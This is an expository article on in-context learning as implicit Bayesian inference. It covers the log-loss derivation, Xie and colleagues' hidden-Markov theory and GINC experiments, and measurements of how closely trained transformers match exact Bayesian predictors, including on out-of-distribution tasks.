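# In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, and what happens on tasks outside the pretraining distribution

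## Predicting a sequence when the task is hidden

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which used it to describe a behavior of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Given a few worked examples of a task as ordinary text, GPT-3 often handled the next case correctly.

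*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that lists French words with their English translations: maison → house, chat → cat, chien →. The right continuation is "dog", though nothing in the prompt mentions translation. Prompts can also be made of numbers. After the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (5, 15), the natural answer for the input 4 is 12, because every pair fits the rule "multiply by three". Garg and colleagues trained networks on a harder version, in which each input is a list of 20 numbers and the hidden rule is a linear function with 20 weights.

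In each prompt, a hidden parameter called the latent task generated the sequence. It is "translate into English" in one case and the multiplier 3 in the other. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns such a task from scratch from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The Bayesian account of in-context learning makes this question partly mathematical, because it specifies the best possible prediction for a model trained on a given range of tasks.

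The Bayesian account is one of several. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), also covers work on the internal circuits that copy earlier patterns, and work that likens a network's processing of a prompt to steps of gradient descent. Those explanations mostly address how a network computes its answer, while the Bayesian account addresses which answer it should reach, so both can be true.

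### Training on a stream of tasks

In the cleanest version of the set-up, which is artificial, an experimenter chooses a distribution over tasks, then repeats the following loop, usually with a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

1. Draw a task θ from the distribution.
2. Generate a sequence of tokens from θ.
3. At each position, have the network assign probabilities to the next token, and charge it the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came.
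4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, throw θ away and start again with a new task.

The network only ever receives the sequence. It gets no label for θ and no signal that "tasks" exist.

The general argument about what this loop produces comes from two papers. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes it for networks with memory that predict sequences. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) makes it for datasets. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues drew synthetic datasets from a prior, hid some of the labels in each, and trained a transformer, which they called a prior-data fitted network, to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset. Ordinary pretraining on text has no explicit step in which someone draws a task, so applying the argument to documents required further theory. *An Explanation of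 In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to documents with a hidden Markov model.

Some standard vocabulary is needed to say what the loop does. Write c for the context so far and y for the next token. The distribution over tasks, P(θ), is the prior. The likelihood, P(c | θ), is the probability that task θ generates the context c. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each task given the context:

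P(θ | c) = P(θ) P(c | θ) / P(c), where P(c) = Σ P(θ) P(c | θ), summing over all tasks.

Each task makes its own forecast of the next token. Averaging those forecasts with the posterior as weights gives the posterior predictive:

p(y | c) = Σ P(θ | c) P(y | θ, c).

If θ varies continuously, integrals replace the sums. The support of the prior is the set of tasks it gives weight to. A task outside the support starts at probability zero and stays there whatever the context contains, because Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales.

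### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

Training sequences that begin with the same context c can come from different tasks. A task is more common among these sequences if the experimenter draws it often and if it is likely to generate c, so the tasks appear in the proportions P(θ | c). The next token across the whole group therefore has the distribution p(y | c). Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered" because the sampling process itself weights the tasks by their posterior probabilities, before the network is trained.

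Now take any predictor q. Its expected log loss at context c splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [ p(y | c) / q(y | c) ].

The first part is the entropy of the next token, which no choice of q can change. The second is the KL divergence, written KL(p ‖ q): the expected extra log loss from forecasting with q when p generates the data. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q give every token the same probability. Averaging over contexts gives

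excess loss of q = Σ P(c) KL( p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) ).

So the posterior predictive is the unique minimiser of the expected loss on every context with P(c) > 0. The loss does not constrain predictions on contexts with zero probability. Müller and colleagues prove the corresponding result for prior-data fitted networks, whose training loss equals this expected KL divergence plus a constant. Researchers now use the same identity to measure how far a model is from the exact Bayesian predictor. For example, Feder and Urbanke (2026) report this gap for a transformer in bits per token in *Learning Source Structure*.

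The choice of loss matters a little. Garg and colleagues trained on squared error instead, which is minimised by the posterior predictive mean, a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

A forecaster who knew the true task θ* could do only slightly better than the Bayesian average. The Bayesian probability of a whole sequence is a sum over tasks that includes P(θ*) times the probability θ* gives the sequence, so the total extra log loss, called the regret, cannot exceed log 1/P(θ*). With 1,024 equally likely tasks, this limit is 10 bits for the whole sequence, whatever its length. Ortega and colleagues use this bound to show that the regret per token shrinks in proportion to one over the sequence length. The bound is infinite for a task with prior probability zero, a case statisticians call misspecification.

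### Seven heads in ten tosses

Let the task be a coin's bias, its probability θ of landing heads, and let the experimenter draw θ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each sequence. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the likelihood of a given bias is θ⁷(1−θ)³. The prior is flat, so the posterior has that same shape, with its peak at 0.7 and a longer tail towards the lower values. The forecast of heads is the average of θ under the posterior:

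∫ θ⁸(1−θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1−θ)³ dθ = 8/12 ≈ 0.667, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The general rule is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which Ortega and colleagues use as their own worked case.

Suppose training includes 1.1 million sequences. Under a uniform prior, all eleven head counts in ten tosses are equally common, so about 100,000 sequences have 7 heads in the first ten tosses. Roughly 66,700 of those have heads on the next toss. To lower its log loss, a network only has to match that frequency, and its training doesn't need to include explicit information about priors or integrals.

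Forecasting the observed frequency, 0.7, would add only about 0.004 bits of expected loss at this point. But after three heads in three tosses the observed frequency is 1, and forecasting it gives an infinite loss if the next toss is tails. The Bayesian forecast there is 4/5, which means that under this prior tails comes up one time in five.

The same tosses give a different forecast under a different prior. In one training condition of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Seven heads in ten tosses then favour 0.8 over 0.2 by 256 to 1, and the forecast probability of heads is 0.80. This prior gives a bias of 0.7 zero probability, and no sequence of tosses can raise it, even if 0.7 is the coin's true bias.

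### "Implicit", "amortised" and the conditions

The inference is implicit because neither the data nor the loss contains θ. The network is trained only to predict a distribution over the next token, and the averaging over tasks comes from sampling the training sequences across tasks. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables, describes the model as marginalising the latent task without explicitly inferring it. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that two quite different posteriors can have the same mean, so a network whose average forecasts agree with Bayes' rule may still have the wrong posterior.

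"Amortised" here means that almost all the computation happens during training, after which each new prompt needs only one pass through the network. Conventional Bayesian methods usually compute or approximate the posterior afresh for every new dataset. Müller and colleagues spent 3 hours and 14 minutes fitting a transformer to a prior over random neural networks. Predictions for all 20 of their small test tables together then took as little as 13 seconds.

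The derivation describes the minimiser of the loss. An actual network reaches it only under idealised conditions, which Aswadi and colleagues list as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation.

The data condition is the easiest to approach in synthetic experiments, because the experimenter can generate new sequences at every step. Müller and colleagues note that overfitting in the usual sense then cannot occur: any genuine fall in the expected loss brings the network closer to the exact posterior predictive. (If the tasks themselves come from a short fixed list, fresh sequences bring the network closer to the Bayesian predictor for that list, which may not be the one the experimenter had in mind.)

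The capacity a network needs depends on how much of the context it has to keep track of. Ten tosses of the coin can come out in 1,024 orders, but only the number of heads matters, which leaves eleven cases. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its internal states. Although nobody had programmed the network to count, the states formed nearly the same lattice that the theory gives for a machine that counts heads and tails, with "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" leading to the same place. For tasks without this symmetry, the number of histories that need their own forecast can grow exponentially with length, so a network of fixed size will have to approximate.

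Optimisation is the least predictable of the three. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the minimiser, and say that the shape of the loss surface and the choice of optimiser are among the things that can prevent it.

### Four meanings of "outside the pretraining distribution"

Researchers have asked at least four different questions about whether in-context learning works outside the pretraining distribution, and the derivation has different implications for each.

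Suppose an experimenter samples 1,000 regression vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trains a model only on those, and tests it on a newly sampled vector. The new vector comes from the same Gaussian, but the prior used in training covers only the original 1,000. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, describe success in this case as close to paradoxical, because the Bayes-optimal solution to the training problem treats every prompt as evidence about one of those 1,000 tasks.

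Garg and colleagues instead gave every training sequence its own new vector, so their network was trained on 32 million vectors. Using the best of these on a test prompt would have given an error of about 0.2, but the network's error after 40 examples was below 0.001. The test vectors were new, but they lay well inside the support of a continuous prior, so Bayes' rule predicts this success. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) treats a new task from the same distribution as the standard case and uses "shift" only when the distribution of tasks itself changes.

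**The test tasks can come from a part of the task space that training left out.** *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trains on tasks from one region of the space and tests on tasks from elsewhere in it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves out directions instead, by confining the training vectors to a low-dimensional subspace, and uses the angle between subspaces to measure how far the test vectors depart from it.

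A bound in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows why the prior's support matters. The test error is at most the error on the training distribution multiplied by the largest ratio of the test density to the prior density. If training draws coin biases evenly from 0 to 1 and the test draws them evenly from 0.9 to 1, the ratio is 10, so the average error can grow at most tenfold. If training covers only biases up to 0.5 and the test coin has bias 0.7, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, although the network may still predict well.

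A task can fall outside the pretraining distribution because it belongs to a new function class or because it combines familiar tasks in a new way. For example, a network trained on linear functions might face a quadratic one, which no setting of the linear weights can express. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider new combinations in long jobs for language-model agents, such as extracting a field from a record, transforming it and aggregating the results, where each step occurred in pretraining but the complete job has prior probability zero.

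**An unfamiliar prompt.** A prompt can present an ordinary task in a way that never occurred in training. Tong and colleagues give the example of a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply", when the model's training data contained the word mostly in code, where it means "undo". Garg and colleagues put the examples in one region of the input space and the query in another. Feder and Urbanke scramble the labels of a 64-symbol source. In another test, they change the source's transition probabilities after 256 tokens, although the model was trained only on sources whose probabilities stay fixed.

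A single experiment may involve two of these categories. None exactly matches the condition in the derivation, which concerns prompts, not tasks. The loss determines the forecast on contexts that training can produce, those with P(c) > 0.

A task from outside the support can easily generate such a context. For example, the network trained on coins with biases up to 0.5 might see 7 heads in 10 flips. About 2% of its training sequences open with that count, because a fair or slightly unfair coin sometimes produces it. The optimal forecast is 0.43, and an answer of 0.67 would be an error by the standard of the network's own training. After 70 heads in 100, Bayes' rule still gives a unique optimal forecast, 0.49, but fewer than one training sequence in a million opens with that count. The excess loss weights every context by its probability, so answering 0.7 would add less than a ten-millionth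 of a bit to the network's average loss at that position, and training puts almost no pressure on the network to learn the optimal forecast.

Other contexts have probability zero under the pretraining distribution. Suppose the 1,000 regression vectors generate their training data without noise. A few example pairs from a new vector will then fit none of the 1,000 exactly, so every likelihood is zero and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Müller and colleagues therefore claim agreement with the posterior predictive only where the prior gives the data positive density. Tong and colleagues study instructions that were never paired with the task in pretraining. They state that the pretraining distribution alone does not determine the prediction in this case, so their proofs rely on an explicit assumption about how the model's scoring extends to unfamiliar instructions. Without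 such an assumption, as Ortega and colleagues observed in 2019, accuracy on inputs that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalises. Their examples include sequences longer than any in the training set.

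## How a prompt can select a concept learned in pretraining

Few documents look like a prompt for in-context learning. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt about nationalities, with "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines. GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". But a biography that has just mentioned Einstein's nationality would normally go on to his occupation, and a sudden jump to Gandhi is very unlikely. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect statistical model of documents would still complete such a prompt correctly.

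### A hidden concept behind each document

Their model gives each document one latent task, called a concept, and generates the text with a hidden Markov model. At each step, the current hidden state produces a visible token, and the model then moves at random to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The concept θ is the table of these transition probabilities. In a biography, the hidden states might stand for a name, a nationality and an occupation, so the "biography" concept is roughly the rule that a nationality tends to follow a name and an occupation tends to follow a nationality.

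The hidden Markov model generates each document using a single θ drawn from the prior. Because all the sentences in a document share θ, the early ones carry information that a network needs to predict the later ones well. Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach a network to infer tasks, even if the training data contain no prompts.

A prompt comes from a different process than the pretraining documents. A single concept θ*, the prompt concept, generates n examples of k tokens each. The first k−1 tokens of an example are the input and the last is the output. Each example starts from a fresh hidden state and then follows the transitions of θ*. A delimiter, such as a new line, separates the examples, and the prompt ends with a test input without its output. The tokens within each example are typical of θ*, but the transitions between examples may be very unlikely under it.

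### Evidence inside the examples, error at the joins

Write S for the examples, x for the test input and y for its output. The posterior predictive weights each concept's forecast, p(y | S, x, θ), by that concept's posterior, which is proportional to p(S, x | θ) p(θ). Dividing by p(S, x | θ*), which depends on neither θ nor y, gives

p(y | S, x) ∝ ∫ p(y | S, x, θ) · exp(n·rₙ(θ)) · p(θ) dθ, where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ*) ].

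rₙ(θ) measures, per example, how much better or worse θ explains the prompt than θ* does. It is zero when θ = θ*, so the exponential factor for θ* is always 1. If rₙ(θ) converges to a negative value for every other concept, the other factors shrink exponentially as n grows, until only θ* contributes to the forecast. The prompt has then selected a concept, although the calculation only averages over concepts and has no separate selection step.

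Within an example, the evidence favours θ* because θ* generated the tokens. On average, token j lowers the log-likelihood of a rival concept θ, relative to that of θ*, by KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ), the KL divergence between their predictions for that token. The joins between examples can favour the rival, since a concept for lists of people, for instance, might give the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" a much higher probability than the biography concept does.

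Xie and colleagues limit this effect by assumption. No rival can make delimiters too much more likely than θ* does, and θ* must give every hidden state and every transition some minimum probability. They then show that

lim rₙ(θ) < −Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) + ε_start + ε_delim,

with the sum running over the k tokens of an example. The term ε_start allows for examples that begin in states where documents seldom begin, and ε_delim allows for differences in how concepts treat delimiters. The *distinguishability condition* is that, for every rival θ, the sum of the KL terms exceeds the two error terms.

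Suppose each example supplies 3 bits of evidence against a rival concept and the error terms total 1 bit per example. The rival then loses at least 2 bits per example in the long run, so ten typical examples reduce its weight relative to θ* by a factor of about a million. If the error terms totaled 4 bits, the proof would give no guarantee, and more examples would not help, because each one adds another join, with its own error. Longer examples would help, since they add evidence without adding joins.

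By Theorem 1, if the distinguishability condition and the other assumptions hold, the most probable output under the pretraining distribution becomes the most probable output under the prompt distribution as n grows without limit. The predictor therefore reaches the lowest possible error rate. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the predicted probabilities may still be inaccurate.

Some concepts will be too similar to θ* to meet the condition, especially if θ varies continuously. But a concept that fails it has a total KL divergence from θ* no larger than the error terms. Spread over the k tokens of an example, that divergence is small per token, so the concept gives nearly the same forecasts as θ* and using it adds little error. Theorems 2 and 3 show that, with unlimited examples, the error above the optimum is roughly O(1/k), so it shrinks as examples get longer. Theorem 2 requires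 the forecasts to change smoothly with θ. Theorem 3 drops that requirement but averages over test inputs of random length.

### The task must be in the family

One assumption of the theorem is that θ* belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining documents, which Xie and colleagues call well-specification. The theorem can apply to the prompt about nationalities, even though that prompt is a very unlikely document, because its examples follow a pattern found in biographies. If no concept in the family linked names to nationalities, no term in the integral would keep its factor of 1, and the theorem would not apply.

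The theorem also assumes that the network has learned the distribution of documents exactly. This is a strong assumption, because predictions in contexts as rare as these prompts have little effect on the training loss, so two networks could have the same loss on documents and give quite different answers to prompts.

### Experiments on an artificial language

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small dataset called GINC. Each hidden state pairs one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, and a fixed table assigns a token to each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next, as it would in a biography, while the property changes according to the concept. The training set had 1,000 documents from 5 equally likely concepts, totaling about 10 million tokens. The prompts had between 0 and 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always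 the most probable next token, so a perfect score was possible.

Accuracy generally rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The experimenters compared transformers of three sizes with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The table gives each model's loss on held-out documents and its accuracy on prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

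| Model | Parameters | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50; 60.2% | 1.59; 67.4% | 1.45; 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33; 81.2% | 1.42; 84.6% | 1.28; 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33; 84.7% | 1.43; 88.7% | 1.28; 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35; 95.8% | 1.44; 95.8% | 1.31; 99.2% |

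With the two smaller vocabularies, the 16-layer transformer was a few points more accurate than the 12-layer one at almost the same loss. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models may improve at in-context learning even when their loss does not. The evidence for that is thin, since the uncertainty ranges overlap and the gain disappears with 150 tokens. The LSTM is better evidence that a network's loss on documents does not determine its accuracy on prompts. With 50 tokens, its loss was slightly worse than that of the 16-layer transformer, but its accuracy on prompts was 11 points higher.

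The LSTM's results on GINC don't show that LSTMs are better at in-context learning in general. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model. They also trained it for 10 passes through the data, against 5 for the transformers. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, later trained a modified transformer on GINC that was more accurate than their LSTM.

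The scores also combine a network's ability to infer the concept with its ability to infer the current hidden state. The hidden state is harder to infer when many states share a token, so a larger vocabulary makes the task easier even though it increases the number of possible answers.

Three further tests, all with the 4-layer transformer, changed the concepts themselves:

- After training on documents from a single concept, the network got no benefit from additional examples.
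- In-context learning also failed after training on random data that contained every possible transition between tokens. Exposure to varied transitions was therefore not enough.
- The network trained on the usual 5 concepts failed on prompts from 5 new, randomly generated concepts.

The failure on new concepts is the most relevant result for learning outside the pretraining distribution, and one would expect it from a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the five training concepts. It does not seem limited to transformers. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) reports the same failure on five new concepts for a clone-structured causal graph, a probabilistic sequence model with a very different design. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which also experiments on GINC, reports that in-context learning fails when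 the data do not match the topic.

Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Dedieu and colleagues added a bottleneck that forced the transformer's internal state through a limited set of discrete codes. After training on GINC, the map of transitions between codes had five clusters, one for each concept. But a network can do well on GINC by recognising only five patterns, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen after training on thousands.

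Two other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some effect of order is compatible with exact Bayesian inference, because a hidden Markov model treats each join between examples as a real transition, but the experiment did not measure how much of the variation comes from this. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format lowers accuracy at first. Their theorem does not rule out such a dip, since it describes the limit of infinitely many examples.

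*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* also conjectures how a network might succeed on some new concepts. A concept might combine semantics and syntax, and pretraining might include only some of the possible pairs. A network that had learned general syntactic operations, such as copying or reordering, could then apply them to semantic content they had never appeared with. In Bayesian terms, the network would act as if its prior covered every pair, including those missing from the training data. The GINC experiments did not test this, because their new concepts were random transition tables rather than recombinations of old ones.

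### What later proofs relaxed

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, removed two of the theorem's more artificial features. They allow documents to come from almost any mixture of tasks, not only hidden Markov models. They also show that a finite number of examples is enough, and that this number grows only polynomially as the required accuracy increases. They still assume that text on either side of a delimiter is nearly independent within each task, and that the tasks differ enough for the evidence to outweigh the effect of the joins between examples.

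Wies and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone can reveal the task. For example, a list of film reviews suggests sentiment classification whatever labels follow them, and the network can then use the correct labelling from pretraining. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it.

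They allow for imperfect pretraining, but require the network's error to be small after every possible string, however rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, call this unrealistic. They instead bound the error averaged over the pretraining distribution, and show that the bound shrinks as the training set grows and the transformer gets deeper. To extend the bound to prompts, they assume that no prompt is more than κ times as likely in use as in pretraining. The average error on prompts is then at most κ times the average error in pretraining.

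For the prompts Xie and colleagues had in mind, κ could be enormous. If each join is ten times less likely in documents than in prompts, a prompt with ten joins can be ten billion times less likely in documents. The guarantee is then of little use unless the pretraining error is extremely small.

Zhang and colleagues also connect the Bayesian average, known in statistics as Bayesian model averaging, to attention. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier positions. When the hidden task is a linear map with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the average forecast is a weighted sum of the earlier outputs, with weights that depend on how similar each earlier input is to the new one. Attention has the same general form. Under further assumptions, standard softmax attention approaches a constant multiple of this forecast as the prompt gets longer. A transformer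 could therefore plausibly carry out the averaging, though this doesn't prove that training teaches it to do so.

The word "selection" fits GINC well, because once a network has identified which of the five concepts applies, it has nothing more to learn about the task. In other task families, it also has to learn the details of the particular task. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a mixture of function types, where each prompt is generated by drawing a type, such as linear functions, and then a particular function of that type. They prove that the error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error is at most about the minimax risk for the type, which is the worst-case error of the best method for someone who knows the type from the start. Further examples reduce this remaining error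 by narrowing down the function, which need not have occurred in training.

All of these proofs require, in some form, that the test task lie within the prior's support. Wakayama and Suzuki let the distribution of inputs change, and show that the network's departure from the Bayesian predictor grows at most in proportion to the size of the change, but they keep the distribution of tasks fixed. Wies and colleagues' proof requires the task to be a component of the pretraining mixture with at least some minimum probability. They cite evidence that language models can learn tasks absent from pretraining, and leave extending their proof to such tasks as an open question.

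## How closely trained transformers match the exact Bayesian predictor

Proofs about implicit Bayesian inference assume that training brings a network close to the Bayesian predictor. Experimenters can check this directly on tasks simple enough for a computer to calculate the exact posterior predictive. They train a network on sequences from a family of such tasks, then compare its forecasts with the exact ones after every token of new sequences. They can't run this test on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the prior it came from.

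Feder and Urbanke report the gap in log loss between the network and the exact predictor. Averaged over the training prior, this gap is the KL divergence between the two forecasts. For a single task the gap can be negative, since the exact predictor is optimal only on average over the prior.

In their simplest test, they trained one two-layer transformer on tosses of coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with biases spread uniformly from 0 to 1. They then ran both on the same sequences, all from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. The network trained on only those two biases should do better, and Bayes' rule predicts the gap. Compared with a predictor that knows the bias, an exact Bayesian predictor with the two-point prior loses about 1 bit over the whole sequence, because it must work out which coin is in use. One with the uniform prior must estimate the bias from scratch and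 loses about 3.3 bits over 257 tosses. Measured over 256 predictions, the total loss was lower with the two-point prior than with the uniform prior by 2.290 bits for the exact predictors and 2.293 bits for the networks, each with a standard error of 0.015. Each network's total loss was less than 0.002 bits above that of its own Bayesian predictor.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses a task that rules out memorisation. Each sequence reveals a random permutation of the numbers 1 to 20, one input-output pair at a time. After seven pairs, the correct forecast for a new input divides the probability equally among the 13 unused outputs. Training used 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible permutations. On new permutations, the transformer's forecasts had a KL divergence of about 0.001 bits from the exact ones. The researchers checked KL divergence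 because their main measure compares only the entropies of the two forecasts, and a forecast can have the right entropy but favour the wrong tokens.

The Bayesian optimum is the same for every architecture, but some architectures get much closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues gave models a prompt listing 16 cue–target pairs, then tested them on recalling the target of one cue. The transformer was always right. Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, scored 97.8%, and an LSTM scored 0.5%, which is about chance.

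### Hidden structure and the size of the network

Unlike a coin, which has one unknown number, Feder and Urbanke's product sources have many, with a structure that a good predictor can exploit. Each token stands for a pair of values that change independently, each according to its own table of transition probabilities. If each value has eight possibilities, there are 64 tokens. A predictor that ignores the pairing has to learn a 64-by-64 table from the prompt, while one that uses it needs to learn only two 8-by-8 tables.

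If every training sequence assigns the pairs to tokens in the same way, a two-layer transformer comes fairly close to the exact Bayesian predictor. Its largest gap was 0.124 bits, after 32 tokens, and by 1,024 tokens the gap was below 0.01 bits. Four-layer networks with the same amount of training had a largest gap of less than 0.05 bits.

The harder version uses a new assignment for every sequence, so the same token can stand for different pairs in different sequences. One side of the pair has two values and the other has eight, which makes 16 tokens and about 259 million distinct assignments, and the exact predictor sums over all of them. The table gives regret in bits per token for two training runs of each network, relative to a forecaster who knows the assignment and both transition tables.

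| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens | Total gap to Bayes over 1,024 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | – | 0.0378 | 0 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.1430; 0.1335 | 108; 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.1283; 0.1199 | 100; 99 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.1091; 0.0751 | 94; 56 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.1067; 0.0563 | 89; 37 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.0402; 0.0397 | 9.6; 8.5 |

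A Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as one unstructured chain has a regret of 0.124, so the two-layer networks were barely using the pairing. Four times as much training improved them only slightly, which suggests that they were too small for the task. The eight-layer networks came within about 0.002 bits of exact Bayes, and the second half of their training more than halved the gap that remained at the midpoint.

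Feder and Urbanke made the networks wider as they made them deeper, going from about half a million parameters with two layers to about 26 million with eight. Their results therefore show an effect of size but don't separate the effect of depth from that of width. The random seed also matters, since two four-layer networks that differed only in their seed ended with gaps of 0.069 and 0.019 bits.

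Even the best networks match the Bayesian predictor much more closely at some points in a sequence than at others. For eight-layer networks, the gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times the gap after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke argue that the right forecast is harder to approximate in the middle of a sequence because it depends on weighing many candidate assignments that are all still plausible. Early on, the posterior still resembles the prior, and late in the sequence it has settled on one assignment.

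An average can also hide errors in rare situations, so Feder and Urbanke looked separately at tokens appearing for the first time in a sequence. The prompt has no examples of what follows such a token, but in one of their sources, the transition probabilities of all 64 tokens are variations on a single hidden frequency table, so transitions from other tokens carry some information. After 64 tokens in one setting, exact Bayes was 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess, and an eight-layer network was 0.793 bits better. In a control source with no hidden table, the corresponding network correctly gained almost nothing.

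Joo and Klabjan (2025) found in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* that in-context learning at first matches the efficiency of a Bayes-optimal estimator but falls well behind it on long prompts. Efficiency here means how many observations a method needs to reach a given accuracy. A method can be much less efficient than exact Bayes even when the gap in loss is tiny, because the regret of exact Bayes itself shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the prompt length. Suppose an eight-layer network's gap stayed at 0.002 bits however long the sequence became. Exact Bayes would reach a regret of 0.004 bits after about 10,000 tokens, and the network would need about 20,000.

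### Mixtures of function families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on mixtures of different kinds of function. In the case they could solve exactly, every task is a linear function with ten weights. The first weight is 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine come from a standard Gaussian. The two families are equally common in training. The Bayesian forecast for a prompt P is then

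M(P) = β₁M₁(P) + β₂M₂(P), where βᵢ = αᵢpᵢ(P) / [α₁p₁(P) + α₂p₂(P)].

Here Mᵢ is the best forecast given that the task belongs to family i, αᵢ is that family's share of the training data, and pᵢ(P) is the probability density of the prompt P under that family.

Suppose the prompt has one example, whose input has a first coordinate of 1 and whose output is 3. The squares of the other nine coordinates add up to 9, which is typical. This output is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the family with first weight 3 as under the family with first weight −3, so β₁ is 0.88. The Bayesian forecast then uses a first weight of 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3, or about 2.3, which no function in training had.

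Panwar and colleagues could check this, because a linear function's weights can be worked out from its outputs. They collected the transformer's answers to 20 new inputs after the same prompt and solved the resulting equations. The implied weights were almost identical to the Bayesian average at every prompt length, and the errors matched too. Panwar and colleagues argue that this challenges the idea that a network first recognises the task and then solves it, since the Bayesian average does both at once. The result rules out a network that commits to one family after the first example, but it is weaker evidence about the order of a network's internal steps.

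Bayes' rule also accounted for an apparent preference for simple functions. Panwar and colleagues trained one transformer on sums of waves that could all use the same ten frequencies, and it favoured none of them. They trained another on ten families of functions, the first limited to the lowest frequency, the second to the lowest two, and so on. After two examples, this second transformer favoured low frequencies. That preference was already in the prior, because the lowest frequency occurs in all ten families and the highest in only one. Training data weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference.

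For many of their other function families the exact posterior is out of reach. There they compared the transformer with sampling methods or with strong standard algorithms, and agreement with those is weaker evidence. (They also tested function classes missing from training, where the networks did depart from Bayes' rule.)

A network can look worse than it is when it is compared with a test that is given the true parameters. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) gave a two-layer transformer 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions, drawn from two Gaussian distributions, and had it classify a new point. The optimal method is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the new point is under each distribution. When the distributions differed in variance, the transformer was right 83.0% of the time, against 84.0% for a test that used the true parameters.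 When they differed in mean, the transformer was right 78.3% of the time and the test 84.6%.

The network is probably close to the Bayesian optimum on both tasks, and most of the larger shortfall seems to come from the small number of examples. Chaudhry and Gadkari read that shortfall as a sign that the network only approximates the optimal rule, but an exact Bayesian predictor would also have to estimate the parameters from the prompt. Sixteen points per class supply 256 numbers, which is plenty for estimating a variance but much less help in finding a direction in 16 dimensions. The line joining the two class averages will typically have a cosine of about 0.82 with the true direction, and even an ideal classifier would then score only about 79%.

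### Different posteriors with the same forecast

A network may have a different posterior from a Bayesian predictor even if their average forecasts match. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem that has two unknown weights, w₁ and w₂. The prompt contains one example, with input (1, 1) and output 1, so the weights must add up to about 1.

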